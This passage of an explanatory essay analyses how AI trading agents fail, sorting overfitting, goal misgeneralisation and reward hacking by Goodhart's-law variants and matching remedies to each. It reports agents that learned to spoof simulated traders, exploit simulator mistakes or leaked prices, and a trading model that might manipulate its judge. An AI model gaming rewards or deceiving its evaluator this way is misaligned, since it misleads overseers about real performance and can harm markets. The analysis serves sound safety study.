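The language model that Sun and colleagues trained on returns is a better candidate. In the US test it could still read the news and assemble a portfolio, and the untrained model had earned more there, which suggests that the ability existed. Sun and colleagues believe the trained model had learned to buy the previous year's winners, though this has not been tested. If so, it was competently pursuing something that had only coincided with profit in training.

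Making an agent more capable may not help with goal misgeneralisation. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a system with the wrong goal can do more harm if it plans better. For example, a trading agent that had learned to stay invested would lose more in a crash if it had also learned to borrow cheaply.

"Overfitting" seems the best name for the rules found in random prices, the execution agents that memorised prices, and the research agents' lucky strategies. "Reward hacking" is more useful for failures that unlimited data would not fix, such as the agent that learned to spoof, the market maker that bet on its inventory, and the model rewarded for labelling Bitcoin's direction. It also covers strategies that exploited leaked prices or a simulator's mistakes, because their scores counted profits they could not have made in a real market. Models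 that recall past outcomes belong in this group if a developer picks them by their backtest profit, although nobody trained them to remember prices for that purpose.

The currency rules whose profits faded do not fit any of the three names well, because they were based on a real pattern that held until the market changed.

More than one label can apply to the same agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a designer can specify a goal imperfectly and the system can also generalise badly from it. The inventory-holding market maker may be an example, because its reward left out risk and it may also have learned to hold particular shares because they had risen during training.

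### Matching remedies to causes

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimising a measure can fail. In the regressional kind, selecting for the measure also selects for noise. In the extremal kind, optimisation pushes the measure into a range where its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds. In the causal kind, acting on the measure changes that relationship. The adversarial kind involves other agents whose goals differ from those of the person using the measure.

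Counting tries is a remedy for the regressional kind. Manheim and Garrabrant model the measure as the goal plus random error, just as a backtest score is true value plus luck. They say the effect cannot be avoided, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests it is the easiest kind to beat, using Bayes' rule. These claims are compatible because Bayes' rule corrects the estimate of a strategy's Sharpe ratio without improving the strategy. It is also unclear how to count the tries in a neural network's training.

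Outsiders usually can't tell how many strategies were tested, and banks can exploit this. If investors choose products by their backtests, banks have a reason to search for high scores, whatever the strategies are worth. When a bank discloses only the best result, investors can't calculate how much of it to believe.

Blocking future data addresses a different error. Manheim and Garrabrant describe measures that are affected by something besides the goal, which the user ignores. In a leaking backtest, future information also affects the result. Keeping that information out of the agent's inputs solves the problem, but many studies do not show that they did this. Of the 80 studies of trading agents that Xia and colleagues reviewed, only 50 reported splitting their data consistently by time.

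Filtering a language model's inputs cannot remove what it learned in training, so testing it also requires data from after its knowledge cutoff.

Modelling trading costs and market impact addresses both the extremal and the causal kinds. A simulator that fills every order at the best quoted price is accurate only for small orders, but its reward favours large ones. Charging the price at each level of the order book that an order reaches largely corrects this extremal problem.

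Other traders' reactions are an example of the causal kind. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to using a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, then building so many that they change the wind. Unlike recorded prices, simulated traders can react to an agent, but the agent may learn to exploit them, as the spoofing agent did.

An agent can also use up the opportunity it learned from. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly as fewer remained. As it got better at chopping, it cleared nearly all of them, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. A trading strategy could similarly grow until its own orders remove the price pattern it depends on. A backtest would not reveal this, because the strategy's orders don't change the recorded prices.

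Checking an agent's reasoning is meant to stop training from rewarding lucky trades, but training on a judge's score can cause the same failure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model, a network that learns to score answers. If long answers in its training data tend to be better because they are more informative, the model may learn to reward length itself, and optimising the score then produces longer answers that are no better. A judge of trading arguments could similarly learn to favour ones that cite many figures.

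That would be the causal kind. It would become adversarial if the trading model manipulated the judge, which is one way the "verifier hacking" that Sun and colleagues worry about could happen. Even if no model could fool the judge, we still wouldn't know whether the news predicts returns.

Retraining as markets change is meant to address faded patterns and shifts in market direction. These problems loosely resemble what Manheim and Garrabrant call a change in regime, a form of the extremal kind. In their account, optimisation pushes the system into the new regime, but a market can change on its own. If a pattern fades because competitors start trading on it, the adversarial kind is a closer match.

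Retraining on recent prices also leaves the agent with less data. Cutting five years of prices to one raises the expected best Sharpe ratio among ten worthless strategies from 0.70 to 1.57. An agent trained on only the past year adapts faster to a changed market but fits much more noise. Each round of retraining is another search, which adds to the number of strategies tried.

More varied training data might reduce the need to retrain. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels made the agents much better at pursuing it. Market history is harder to vary. A developer could add mirrored prices, in which every rise becomes a fall, so that staying invested no longer makes money on average, but this would hide any real tendency of the market to rise. Shah and colleagues warn that it is hard to anticipate which constant features of the training data will later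 change. For example, an agent trained in years of low interest rates may depend on low rates in ways that nobody notices until rates rise.
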